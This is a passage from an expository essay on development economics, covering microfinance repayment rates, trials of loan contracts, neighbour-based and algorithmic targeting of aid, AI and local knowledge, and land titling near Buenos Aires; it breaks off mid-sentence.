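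Bank staff visited each business and estimated repayment capacity from the cash flows that borrowers reported, so the bank did not depend entirely on what neighbours knew. The weekly meetings also continued, so a woman who missed a payment still did so in public. After the change, women with weaker ties to the rest of their centre had more trouble repaying than comparable women who were still under group liability. Concern for reputation may therefore have kept the others paying. The trials show that a formal guarantee added little to the other pressures on borrowers, which the trials left in place.

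Dropping the guarantee also made the programme more attractive. The converted centres gained more new members and were less likely to close, although average loans were smaller and total lending did not grow. New members there reported fewer times when they had struggled to pay than new members elsewhere did. Giné and Karlan suggest that good payers had been avoiding groups in which they might have to pay for others.

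### What a repayment rate leaves out

Microfinance became known as a way to help the poor largely because borrowers without collateral repaid their loans. By 2008 it had an estimated 130 to 190 million borrowers. Economists also focused on repayment, and Giné and Karlan note that the theoretical literature on group lending was almost entirely about it.

Repayment was a sensible thing to measure. A lender that doesn't get its money back soon has none to lend, and a borrower who repays on time and returns for a larger loan presumably benefited from the first. The repayment rate was also easy to calculate and compare between countries. It therefore became a proxy for both the lender's financial health and the borrower's progress.

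On 43% of loans to existing members in Leyte, the borrower failed to pay the full instalment in at least one week. Yet on average only 0.2% of the balance was still unpaid at the due date. The repayment rate looks almost perfect because it does not record the earlier shortfalls or how a woman found the money to catch up.

Under group liability, a lender's records show a default only when a borrower runs short and her partners don't make up the difference. The guarantee can therefore raise the repayment rate without making anyone better able to repay, by using one poor household's savings to pay another's debts. The figures also omit borrowers whom a group has forced out.

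### Two months without instalments

Most microfinance lenders want the first instalment within a week or two. This lets them spot trouble early, but few businesses funded by a loan can earn money that fast. In *Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?*, Field, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested what borrowers lose by having to start repaying so early.

The researchers worked in Kolkata, India, with Village Financial Services, which lent to women in poor neighbourhoods without group liability. In 2007 the lender formed 169 groups of five, and most members borrowed about 8,000 rupees ($180). The researchers randomly assigned 85 groups to the usual contract, with the first payment after two weeks, and gave the other 84 a two-month grace period. Both sets of groups then repaid every two weeks for 44 weeks and paid the same total interest.

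A loan of 8,000 rupees with 10% interest is repaid in 22 instalments of 400 rupees. Suppose a woman borrows it to buy cloth, which she will embroider and sell as saris, and her first real income will arrive in week ten. Under the usual contract, four instalments fall due before then. To pay them, she has to keep back 1,600 rupees, a fifth of the loan, or sell unfinished stock. With the grace period, she can spend the whole loan on cloth.

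Clients expected to recover only 37% of the value of their stock if they had to sell it within a day, and tailors expected to recover 10% of the value of their raw materials. One sari seller said she earned as little as 300 rupees in bad months, when her monthly payment was 500. The grace period led her to buy more stock, which also got her larger wholesale discounts.

The table combines the averages under the usual contract with the estimated effects of the grace period.

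| | Usual contract | Grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loan spent on business | 6,142 rupees | 6,507 rupees |
| Started a new business | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Loan not fully repaid a year after the due date | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Average debt still unpaid at that point | 70 rupees | 218 rupees |
| Weekly profit almost three years after the loan | 1,579 rupees | 2,224 rupees |

The grace period left about 149 rupees more unpaid per client, a one-time loss. Almost three years after the loan, it was associated with about 645 rupees more profit per client every week. The lender bore the loss and had no share in the gain, so a lender that compared the contracts by repayment would have chosen the one without the grace period, under which clients earned less.

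The size of the profit gain is uncertain. Much of it came from a few very successful businesses, and the estimate ranges from 29% to 57% depending on how the researchers treat the highest figures. The gain also seems large for a difference of only 365 rupees in initial investment. Field and colleagues calculate that it is plausible if clients with a grace period earned higher returns from investments that were riskier and harder to sell, and reinvested those returns for three years. Household income, which they measured with a separate question, was about 20% higher.

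The extra defaults don't seem to come from clients who never meant to pay, because both groups were equally likely to make the first payment and to repay at least half the loan. Clients with a grace period were also less likely to have closed a business by the end of the study (31% compared with 39%). Some may have had worse months because they took more risk, while others may have paid late because they refused to break up a business that was doing well. The researchers had no monthly profit data from the year of the loan, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

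A lender could in principle offer the grace period at a higher interest rate. In a simulation based on the Kolkata data, the annual rate would have to rise from 17.5% to at least 25% to cover the additional defaults, and to about 38% once the more expensive loan attracted riskier clients. If the higher rate caused enough further default, no rate would cover the lender's costs. Lenders who insist on early payment may therefore be responding sensibly to what they can't observe about their clients, as well as protecting their repayment rate. Field and colleagues point out that American governments accept higher default rates. Small-business loans backed by the US Small Business Administration have default rates of 13% to 15%, compared with 2% to 5% on typical microfinance loans, and often have more flexible terms.

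### What the loans did for borrowers

In 2015 Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman brought together six randomized trials of microcredit, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. Where lenders offered loans to whole communities, most eligible households did not borrow. Those that did often put money into a business, but the trials gave little evidence that the average household's income or consumption rose. The trials also did not show the widespread harm that critics had feared.

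One trial can easily miss a modest effect, so Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, analysed seven trials together. Her method gives less weight to a noisy result from one country and more to the average across countries, much as a lender's formula might for an applicant with little credit history. She concludes that the effect of microcredit on household businesses and consumption is unlikely to be transformative and may be negligible. About 60% of the apparent differences between the trials came from sampling variation. Several of the averages include people who never took a loan, which pulls those averages towards zero and makes them a weaker guide to the effect on actual borrowers.

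Households that had run a business before gained more on average in Meager's analysis, though their results also varied more. Banerjee and colleagues found gains for such households too when they returned to Hyderabad, the site of the Indian trial, about six years after the lender had arrived. *Big Loans to Small Businesses* (Bryan, Karlan and Osman, 2023) reports their finding that microcredit had more than doubled the profits of "gung ho entrepreneurs", people who already had a business when the lender came. In a later paper, Meager found signs that credit had lowered returns for some borrowers in Mongolia and Ethiopia.

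Repayment can be high under any of these outcomes. In Kolkata, nearly half the households had at least one wage earner, and a family can repay the loan for a failed market stall out of someone's wages.

### Andhra Pradesh

A household can also repay one lender by borrowing from another, as some users of Kenya's loan apps do. Suppose a family borrows 10,000 rupees for a year at 10% interest but can spare only 500 rupees a year for its debts. When 11,000 rupees fall due, it pays 500 and borrows the other 10,500 from a second lender. After it does the same for two more years, it owes 11,655 rupees, and lenders have recorded the first three loans as fully repaid. If nobody will lend to the family at the end of the fourth year, it can pay only 500 of the 12,820 rupees due.

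In 2010, the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had one of the densest concentrations of microfinance in the world. Lenders there reported that nearly all borrowers paid on time, but many households owed money to several lenders at once. That autumn, newspapers linked a series of suicides to debt and to the methods of collection agents. In October, the state government issued an emergency ordinance restricting how microfinance companies could lend and collect. Most borrowers then stopped paying.

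Critics of the industry blamed the lenders. They said that companies that had raised money from investors competed to lend to the same women, rewarded their staff for growth and couldn't see a client's total debt. Group meetings then became a way to pressure people into making payments they couldn't afford. The lenders blamed the government, which ran its own credit programme through women's self-help groups and so had a reason to damage its rivals. They argued that most borrowers could have kept paying, but stopped because officials and politicians had signalled that they didn't have to.

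The collapse can't settle the dispute, because a lender's books record a missed payment the same way whether the borrower can't pay or no longer sees a reason to. Emily Breza studied an earlier mass default in the state's Krishna district and found that, once collections resumed, borrowers were more likely to repay if other members of their group were close to receiving a new loan. If repayment depends heavily on the prospect of the next loan, any event that puts future lending in doubt can reduce repayment, even among households that could afford their instalments. The two accounts may therefore both be partly true, with refinancing and multiple debts making the system fragile and the ordinance setting off the default. But neither supports the lenders' belief that a repayment rate close to 100% meant their clients were doing well.

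The crisis also produced some of the best evidence in favour of microcredit. Bryan and colleagues report that Breza and Cynthia Kinnan studied the sudden withdrawal of credit that followed and found large effects on household consumption. Earlier trials had mostly measured the effects of lending to a few more people, which may be a poor guide to what happens when lending stops for everyone and the local economy shrinks with it.

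### Perfect repayment in Egypt

Bryan and colleagues studied the Alexandria Business Association, an Egyptian lender with over 400,000 borrowers. Its managers wanted to make larger loans but feared default. In 2016 and 2017, its loan officers nominated clients who had repaid at least three loans and who they thought could handle a larger one. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,004 clients who took part to an offer of either twice or about four times their previous loan.

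All the borrowers eventually repaid. Those with the larger loans were late more often, but their late fees more than covered the cost to the lender. Their average profits were about 9% higher than the other group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the usual measures, the larger loans were safe for the lender but did little for its clients.

Before making the loans, staff asked every client to respond to 50 statements about personality, such as "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later", and to take short tests of reasoning and attitudes to risk. The researchers repeatedly fitted a machine-learning model to one half of the clients and used it to predict how much the larger loan would change the profits of the other half. The larger loan raised monthly profits by 55% of the comparison group's average for the quarter of clients with the best predictions, and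 lowered them by 52% for the quarter with the worst. The 100% repayment rate included both groups.

The lender could not have told these people apart using its ordinary data. A model limited to records such as age, sector, past profits and loan history showed no statistically significant differences in how clients responded. A good record with small loans was even misleading, because the clients harmed by large loans had done better than the others with small ones. Bryan and colleagues think these clients were too optimistic and took extra risk, which helped them when the loan was small but became excessive when it was large. The clients' answers are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

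The researchers had asked loan officers in advance how a larger loan would affect 293 of the clients. The officers rightly expected the clients who turned out to be top performers to be more likely to increase their revenue. But they also thought a larger loan would raise these clients' risk of default by nearly 45%, compared with 25% for the clients it harmed. They were wrong about default, and most of their income was incentive pay that depended on the repayment rate on their loans. An officer received none of this pay if the rate fell below 97%, half if it was between 97% and 98.5%, and all of it only if the rate was higher.

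The Kolkata grace period shows how strict this scale is. With 218 rupees unpaid on a typical debt of 8,800, the repayment rate would have been about 97.5%, and an Egyptian officer would have lost half the incentive pay. Under the usual Kolkata contract, the rate would have been about 99.2%, and the officer would have received full incentive pay.

A lender might instead choose clients by their answers to the personality statements, but the staff who collected those answers had promised that the answers would not affect anyone's loan. Applicants who knew that their answers counted could deny that they act first and worry later, and would lose nothing by doing so. Bryan and colleagues leave open how easily people could manipulate such a test.

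In response to the findings, the lender now rewards officers for the overall profitability of their loans. This gives officers more reason to act on what they know about a client's prospects. But the reward still depends on the lender's profit, and the lender had made money from late fees on the larger loans while a quarter of the borrowers lost about half of their profits.

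## Neighbours' knowledge compared with scores

To find out who would profit from a larger loan, a lender could ask the people who live and trade near the applicants instead of relying on personality questions. Neighbours may know who would use the money well, but they also have reasons to favour friends over rivals.

### Five neighbours in a town hall

Governments in poorer countries commonly offer small firms grants or training, but Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) point out that only a small group of owners tends to turn such help into growth. Those owners are hard to identify in advance. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, Masetto and Ubfal (2023) cite a business plan competition in Nigeria where researchers struggled to predict the top performers, even with machine learning and plenty of data on the entrants.

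In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) asked the neighbours instead. They recruited 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors, hairdressers and grocers, in the Indian city of Amravati, and put those who lived close together into groups of about five. Group members reported visiting one another 22 times a month on average.

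Each group came to a town hall, where the members sat behind privacy screens and ranked one another by how much a $100 grant would raise each person's profits. The researchers used videos and quizzes to make sure people did not confuse this with how much someone already earned. A prosperous grocer with full shelves might gain nothing from $100, while a tailor who turns away work for lack of cloth might gain a lot. A third of the participants then won the grant in a lottery. Because the winners were random, the difference in later earnings between winners and losers of the same rank shows how much the grant raised earnings for people of that rank.

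The average return was 9.5% of the grant per month, or 9.4% in the version Hussam and colleagues published in 2022. Among people their neighbours ranked in the top third, the return was between 24% and 30%. In the bottom two thirds, people who won a grant in the draw did not earn measurably more than those who lost. Giving the grants to top-ranked people instead of drawing lots would have roughly tripled the total return.

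No single neighbour knew everything. Group members agreed completely about a person in fewer than 15% of cases, and each additional report improved the prediction, up to the four that most groups could supply. Adding people's rankings of themselves did not help.

Top-ranked winners worked about ten more hours a week, so part of their return was payment for extra work. When Hussam and colleagues accounted for the value of the owners' labour, the return for the top third fell from about 30% to 23%. The earnings were also self-reported. If boastful people exaggerate in proportion to what they earn, and their neighbours believe them, they would rank highly and appear unusually good at using a grant. The estimates barely changed when the researchers allowed for people's earlier income and profits, so boasting probably doesn't explain much of the result.

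### What the ranks added to the file

The top-ranked owners had two more years of schooling than the bottom-ranked ones and about 50% higher profits, so their neighbours might have been relying on facts any surveyor could record. To check, Hussam and colleagues made a second prediction from recorded facts such as education, assets and past profits, and again looked at the top third.

They first reported that the recorded facts did worse than the ranks at predicting gains in income. Masetto and Ubfal reran their code and found an error that had mixed up the predictions for income and profits. The table shows the monthly return for the top third under each method, using the corrected results.

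| Basis of the prediction | Return in household income | Return in business profits |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' ranks | 30% | 24% |
| Recorded facts | 40% | 26% |
| Both | 47% | 38% |

The recorded facts now perform better than the ranks, and the two together perform best. But much of the facts' success comes from a few high earners. When the researchers used logarithms, which reduce the influence of very large incomes, recorded facts alone no longer separated people who gained from people who didn't, though facts and ranks together still did.

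The comparison also favours the recorded facts because the researchers learned how much weight to give each one by seeing who had profited from the grants. A lender without those results would have to hand out money at random and wait a year to learn the same weights, whereas the neighbours made their predictions before anyone had received a grant.

The ranks worked less well for women, who made up about 40% of the people ranked. Masetto and Ubfal found a clear difference between the top and middle thirds only among men.

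### When the answers decide who gets money

Hussam and colleagues told half the groups that the people their neighbours ranked highest would get extra lottery tickets, and so a better chance of winning the grant. They did this only for the rankings of income, profits and assets, to avoid encouraging lies in the ranking of returns. Accuracy fell by 34% for individual reports and by 30% for group averages.

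People favoured their relatives and close friends. The researchers identified the friends by asking other members of the group who was closest to whom. Some people may also have moved poorer neighbours up the list because they disliked a scheme that gave grants to the richest, but that would not explain why they favoured their families. The lying did not decrease when people had to rank everyone in order, so that they could promote one neighbour only by demoting another.

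Letting the group see everyone's answers improved accuracy when nothing was at stake but made no detectable difference when grants were at stake. Paying for honest answers worked better. To reward honesty when no one can check the answers, the researchers used the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a formula by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes. Each person gives an answer and a forecast of what the others will answer.

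In a yes-or-no version, suppose the question is whether Asha's shop is one of the most profitable in the street, and Bina has forecast that 60% of people will say yes. If Chitra answers yes, the formula raises Bina's forecast to the maximum of 100%. If Chitra answers no, it lowers the forecast by the same amount, to 20%. Chitra's pay depends on how well this adjusted forecast, *y*, predicts the answer of a third neighbour, Deepa. Chitra earns 2y − y² if Deepa says yes and 1 − y² if Deepa says no.

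If Chitra has seen Asha's shop full of customers, she will think it likely that Deepa has too, and might put the chance that Deepa will say yes at 70%. If she has seen the shop empty, she might put it at 45%. Her average earnings are then as follows.

| What Chitra has seen | If she answers yes | If she answers no |
|---|---|---|
| A full shop | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| An empty shop | 0.45 | 0.69 |

She does better by telling the truth in both cases, as long as she expects Deepa to be honest. If all the neighbours agreed beforehand to say yes, and to forecast that everyone would, they would all earn the maximum. The privacy screens made such a deal difficult in a single session, but a lender who came back to the same street every year would have less protection.

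The researchers did not explain the formula to the participants, telling them only that truthful people would earn about 100 rupees more on average, roughly two thirds of a day's wage. An earlier field test in *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) had found that honest answers did give people the highest expected earnings. In Amravati, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of private reports about neighbours when grants were at stake, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. The payments had no effect on what people said about themselves. A single session also cannot show how people would behave once they had learned from experience which answers earned more.

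### Letting local people choose the borrowers

A lender can also leave the choice to local people and give them a stake in the result. Pushkar Maitra and colleagues tested this in West Bengal, where local traders recommended farmers they already did business with for loans and earned a commission that depended on repayment. The loans raised farm incomes. In Thailand, committees of villagers decided who could borrow from funds the government had given each village. Diego Vera-Cossio found that households connected to local leaders had an advantage in getting credit.

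The traders lost income if they recommended a friend who didn't repay, while the Thai committees were lending public money. That could explain the different results, although the programmes also differed in many other ways. Lenders' own staff respond to such incentives too. Hussam and colleagues cite a study in which loan officers held back useful recommendations of borrowers for larger loans until they were paid for making them.

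### Estimating poverty from a refrigerator

Aid agencies usually want to find the poorest households, regardless of how much those households could earn from a grant. Few poor people have payslips, and a full survey of what a family eats and buys is too expensive to run for everyone. Many governments therefore use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from things an interviewer can see or check in about 15 minutes, such as the roof, the number of children and possessions.

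An agency first surveys a few thousand households in detail and finds the weights that best link the visible facts to consumption. With invented weights, the formula might be

log of daily consumption per person = 1.6 + 0.25 (if there is a refrigerator) + 0.15 (if the roof is cement) − 0.08 × (number of children).

A family with a refrigerator, a cement roof and three children scores 1.76, which corresponds to $5.81 a day. Without the refrigerator it would score 1.51, or $4.53. If aid goes to households below $5, owning the refrigerator disqualifies the family. If its only earner lost his job, the neighbours would know, but the family would still own the refrigerator a week later and its score would not change.

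Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared such a test with neighbours' judgment in 640 Indonesian villages. In some villages, the government used the test. In others, villagers met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. The rest combined the two methods. The test was somewhat better at finding households with low consumption, but the advantage was too small to make much difference to a typical programme's effect on poverty. Villagers were more satisfied with the community ranking.

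Favouritism by local leaders did not explain the difference in accuracy. The villagers seem to have had a different idea of poverty, and their choices were closer to people's own views of how poor they were. Consumption is a proxy for need, so choices that depart from it aren't always mistakes. But people do not prefer community selection everywhere. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in Niger in which people were more likely to regard the formula as legitimate.

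### Hidden televisions and altered scores

The family with the refrigerator could qualify for aid by moving it to a cousin's house on the day of the interview. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether households in Indonesia would hide assets in this way. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to the census it used to decide who was poor. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere, but the difference later faded. Television sales and SIM card ownership did not fall.

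People therefore seem to have hidden televisions for a while, without giving them up. The response model used in Kenya would predict this, because failing to mention a television harms a family much less than doing without one to look poor. Hiding assets still makes the records less accurate.

Officials can also alter the records. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied the poverty score that Colombia used for its social programmes. After local officials received the formula, an unusually large number of households began to score just under the eligibility limit. The bunching was greater where elections for mayor were closer, which suggests that some politicians used the score to win votes.

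### Phone records, surveys and village meetings

Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues have tried to avoid interviews by using phone records. Their software learns from a surveyed sample how phone use varies with consumption, then estimates the consumption of everyone else who has a phone. They developed the method in Togo, for a programme run by the government and the charity GiveDirectly. In their data, it found 50% of the poorest 29% of households. A proxy means test found 63%, and choosing the poorest small districts found 48%. The sample included only households whose phone number the researchers could match to records, so these figures exclude people the method can't reach.

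Aiken and colleagues later compared phone data with both surveys and neighbours' knowledge in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly was giving about $300 to each of 22,000 households. They surveyed 5,006 households about their consumption and obtained phone records, with consent, from all four phone companies in the area. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, 12 to 25 residents met to identify the poorest fifth, who would each receive about $9. In a separate survey, people privately rated how well off eight nearby households were.

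| Method | Share of the poorest 21% it found | Cost of each extra household |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 21% | none |
| Community meeting | 26% | $2.33 |
| Private ratings by neighbours | 31% | not reported |
| Phone records | 32% | about zero |
| Proxy means test | 52% | $1.25 |

The community meetings did little better than a lottery. Aiken and colleagues suggest that either some of what the neighbours knew was lost at the meetings, or people there gave weight to other kinds of need, since they were more likely to choose widows and widowers. Another possible reason, suggested by the Indian experiment, is that people at the meetings knew that money depended on their answers, while those who gave private ratings had no reason to lie. Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the meetings systematically excluded ethnic minorities or socially isolated households.

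The comparison also favoured the proxy means test in two ways. The researchers fitted it to consumption and then judged it by consumption, whereas they had asked people at the meetings about "socio-economic status". When they judged all the methods by people's own sense of how poor they were, the private ratings did best and the proxy means test came second. Its data were also fresh, and in another study Aiken and colleagues estimated that a proxy means test becomes 9 percentage points less accurate for each year its data age.

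Adding neighbours' rankings to the test did not improve it in Bangladesh, although in India rankings had improved on predictions from recorded facts. In Bangladesh, the outcome to predict was a family's consumption, which tends to show in its house and possessions. In India, it was what a business owner, such as a tailor, would do with another $100, which a surveyor has less chance of seeing.

Cheap screening leaves more money for aid. In Bangladesh, with a budget of $5 million and 100,000 households to check, the proxy means test would have left $229 for each recipient and phone records $236. Aiken and colleagues compared the benefits by assuming that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. On that basis, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect selection, phone records 45.1%, community meetings 38.8% and a lottery 32.6%. In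 Togo, where the same budget had to cover about twice as many households, phone records did slightly better than the proxy means test, with 68.1% against 65.7%.

Phone records therefore suit programmes with little money for each household they must check. The break-even point was about $15 per household with the Bangladeshi figures, assuming a more typical interview cost of $4, and $51 with the Togolese figures. The cash assistance budgets of 66 out of 95 countries were above both levels.

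These calculations do not account for gaming. Among households with a phone, the Bangladeshi method tended to select those that made fewer calls and sent fewer texts. If people learned this, they could move some of their calls to a second SIM card. The experiment in Nairobi showed how readily people change their phone use for small payments.

In October 2024 the researchers asked 1,100 households in places that had received both kinds of aid what they thought of each selection method. People were 27 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with the community meetings than with the phone method, and 35 points more likely to call them fair, even though the phone method had distributed far more money and was more accurate by one measure. The comparison is loose because the community payments were more recent and the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked.

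### Using language models to read what neighbours say

In all these studies, neighbours could contribute only a rank or a place on a list. The stallholders who know that the vegetable trader kept paying her supplier through a bad season would have to turn that into "second out of five". A language model can process the story itself. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, argue that such models could let large organizations consider context they have always had to discard.

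Kommers and colleagues start from Scott's idea of legibility and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description records that a borrower missed two payments, while a thick one explains what that meant to the people involved, for example that she had spent the money on a funeral her neighbours would have thought it shameful to neglect. Organizations have relied on thin descriptions because only people could write and interpret thick ones, and a bank could not employ someone to do that for every applicant. They think language models could now do part of this work.

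The main practical proposal from Kommers and colleagues builds on qualitative coding. In this method, social scientists write detailed instructions for recognizing something in a text, then score how strongly it is present, perhaps from 0 to 3. Researchers normally write new instructions for each study. Kommers and colleagues want a model to write suitable instructions for each situation and apply them, while human experts check a sample of the results.

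*Meaning Is Not A Metric* argues for a position and reports no trial. It acknowledges that a model might apply one culture's standards to another while making the standardization harder to notice. It also accepts that a government could use the same methods to watch its citizens, and that powerful organizations might not use richer descriptions to benefit anyone.

If the model's score from 0 to 3 decides who gets a loan or aid, applicants and their friends also have a reason to slant their stories to raise it. A model may understand a neighbour's story without being able to tell whether it is true. People in Amravati slanted their answers even when only a few lottery tickets depended on them, and a story leaves more room for this than a rank does. Lenders would still need some way to check the stories or reward honesty.

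Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* who would be in charge if such methods worked. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge that people have of their own time and place, so decisions had to stay with those people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this argument by putting local knowledge into a form that headquarters can copy and by letting headquarters process much more of it.

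The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The three then divide the profit according to what each adds, on average, to the groups they could form. A manager who owns her café can bargain for more because she could carry on without the chain. Let α be the share of her effort's value that she could still produce alone. Let λ be the factor by which her effort's value increases when headquarters directs both cafés together.

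Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her reward for a little more effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could produce a fifth of the value alone, coordination must make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters' own incentives are never weaker under central ownership, so meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall.

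If the manager's knowledge can't be copied, owning the other café gives headquarters no advantage in dealing with her, because that café is useless without its own manager's knowledge. λ then drops out, her reward under central ownership falls to 1/6, and local ownership is better, as Hayek concluded. Once software can copy what both managers know, λ matters again and control may move to the centre.

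Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early examples in retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge may be hard to copy, especially about rare situations, and that laws or public preference may keep people in charge of certain decisions. They also warn that centralization could give people less reason to invest in their own skills. A lender that relied on copied local knowledge would have to worry about this, because markets change and someone has to keep learning who can be trusted.

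Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local decision-makers. A franchise's headquarters has expertise in marketing and supply that its local owners lack, and AI could give a single restaurant the forecasting and stock control of a large chain. By the same reasoning, a village savings group could get credit analysis that only a bank can now afford, and apply it to people its members already know. Goldfarb's argument depends on AI being cheap and widely available, and he sees openly available models and competition between developers as ways to keep it so.

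## What land titles changed in Argentina, Peru and Africa

Neighbours usually know who owns which house. In the settlements around Lima in the 1990s, people used that knowledge to buy, inherit and defend their homes, often without any document from the state. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued that this arrangement kept them poor, because no one outside the neighbourhood could rely on it. He proposed land titles, which are state-registered documents that name the owner of a plot.

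### De Soto's chain

In *The Mystery of Capital* (2000), de Soto wrote that poor people's homes and land were worth trillions of dollars. *Property Rights, Community Public Goods, and Household Time Allocation* (Field 2004) quotes his explanation of why this wealth did so little for them. Without adequate documents, owners could trade it only within "narrow local circles where people know and trust each other", and could not offer it as collateral. With a title, an owner could borrow against her house, invest the money in a business and earn more. The World Bank similarly estimated that informal settlements in Peru held about $20 billion in "sleeping capital", and in 1998 it lent the government $38 million to help register urban property.

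Each step in this chain can fail separately. Even with a title to her house, the vegetable trader may not want to risk losing the house to borrow for a second stall. The bank may not want the house as security either. If it does lend, she may spend the money on a new roof, which would improve her home without raising her income.

A title can also lead to investment without a bank loan. Once the trader no longer fears eviction, she has a reason to spend her savings on a new roof, and she no longer needs to leave someone at home to guard the house. Better houses in a titled neighbourhood are therefore weak evidence for de Soto's argument about credit unless loans paid for them.

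Researchers can't learn much about the effects of land titles by comparing people who have them with people who don't. In Peru, getting a deed once took an average of 43 months and 207 steps in 48 government offices. Families who managed it probably had more money or determination than their neighbours, and might have had better houses even without a deed.

### Thirteen tracts of land near Buenos Aires

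In 1981, about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland in San Francisco Solano, on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They organized through a Catholic chapel and divided the land into regular plots so that it wouldn't become a shantytown. They thought the land belonged to the state, but its thirteen tracts had different private owners.

The families resisted several attempts by the military government to evict them. In 1984, after the return of democracy, the provincial legislature passed a law to compensate the owners and transfer the land to the occupants. The owners of eight tracts accepted the money, and families there began receiving titles in 1989. The owners of the other five sued for more. One case ended in 1998, and the families on that tract then got their titles. The other four cases were still in court more than twenty years after the occupation.

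Whether a family had a title therefore depended on a landowner it had never dealt with. Galiani and Schargrodsky treated this as a natural experiment in *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010). The government had offered similar prices per square metre to the owners who accepted and the owners who sued. The plots were next to one another, and the original occupants in both groups had about six years of schooling. Owners who sued were more likely to share the land with relatives, which may have made it harder for them to agree on a settlement.

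The researchers surveyed 467 households in 2003 and sent architects to assess the houses. Families who arrived late might have known which plots were likely to get titles, so the main comparison included only those who had arrived before 1986. To establish the date, interviewers asked where the family had been living when Diego Maradona scored his "Hand of God" goal in the 1986 World Cup. The researchers returned in 2007 to ask about the children's education.

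| Outcome | Families without a title | Estimated effect of a title |
|---|---|---|
| Good walls | 50% of houses | +20 percentage points |
| Good roof | 32% of houses | +15 points |
| Constructed surface | 67.6 m² | +8.3 m² (12%) |
| Housing quality, scored from 0 to 100 | 22.7 | +8.4 (37%) |
| People in the household | 6.06 | −0.95, to 5.11 |
| Finished secondary school, ages 18 to 20 | 26% | +27 points, to 53% (titled in 1989) |
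| Ever had a mortgage | 0% | +4 points (titled in 1989) |
| Monthly household income | 375 pesos | no detectable change |

Families with land titles did not own more refrigerators, washing machines or televisions than families without them. If the title had simply made them feel richer, they would probably have bought more of these too. The title seems instead to have made building worthwhile, because they could now expect to keep or sell what they built.

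Households with titles were smaller mainly because fewer extended family members lived with them. Families that received titles in 1989 also had fewer children afterwards. Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest that poor people without pensions or savings rely on relatives and children for support in old age, and that secure ownership of a home reduces this need. Owners without a title may also find it harder to turn away relatives who want to move in.

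The gain in schooling appeared only among families titled in 1989, whose children were behind in school for their age by an average of 0.69 fewer years than the children of untitled families. Families titled in 1998 had not had fewer children, so this pattern fits the explanation that parents with fewer children invest more in each one. But the estimate for finishing secondary school is imprecise and covers only people aged 18 to 20.

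Titles brought few families the formal credit that De Soto had predicted. Only 4% of families titled in 1989 had ever had a mortgage, and titled families were no more likely than untitled ones to have a bank account or any formal loan other than a mortgage. Among the untitled, 41% had borrowed from relatives, colleagues, neighbours or friends, and 27% bought groceries on trust. Titles made no difference to either kind of borrowing, which came from people who already knew the families.

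Conditions during the experiment made it hard for titles to increase borrowing. The law barred owners from transferring their plots for ten years, so even the first group could not offer them as collateral until 1999. Argentina's banking system then collapsed in 2001–02, shortly before the survey. But Galiani and Schargrodsky give reasons to expect little lending even in better times. Argentine lenders largely restricted formal credit to people who had held well-paid formal jobs for some time, and 94% of these households were below the poverty line.

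*The effects of land titling on the urban poor* (Cameron, Whitney and Winters, 2015), a replication for the research funder 3ie, reproduced the original results, which held up under different statistical methods. Cameron, Whitney and Winters could not check how Galiani and Schargrodsky had turned survey answers into variables, because the original questionnaires and raw data were not available. Houses improved most where the original squatter was a man or had finished primary school.

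### How titled plots became informal again

Once a family has a title, someone has to update the register whenever the owner dies, divorces or sells. In late 2010, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2016), in *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, surveyed 368 plots in the area whose occupants had been offered titles, and compared the legal owner with the person residents considered the real owner. The two no longer matched on 28.8% of the plots. Of the 136 plots that had changed owners, 106 (77.9%) had done so without the legal formalities.

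| Why the plot changed owners | Plots | Changes registered |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 72 | 10 |
| Divorce or separation | 23 | 6 |
| Sale | 33 | 13 |
| Other family reasons | 2 | 1 |
| New squatters | 6 | 0 |

These families had fought for years to get titles, so they clearly valued them. But the average plot was worth about $11,700, and registering its inheritance cost about $2,300, or roughly five months of a household's income. Registering a purchase cost $3,184. A local estate agent estimated the price difference between houses with and without titles at about 20%, or $2,340 on the average plot. An heir would therefore spend almost as much on registration as it added to the price.

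Galiani and Schargrodsky model the decision as one of timing. Let *v* be what a home is worth to its occupants each year with a valid title, and *p* the fraction of this they still enjoy without one. Registration costs *c*, and the interest rate is *r*. Waiting another year loses them (1 − p)v and saves them rc in interest, so they should register once
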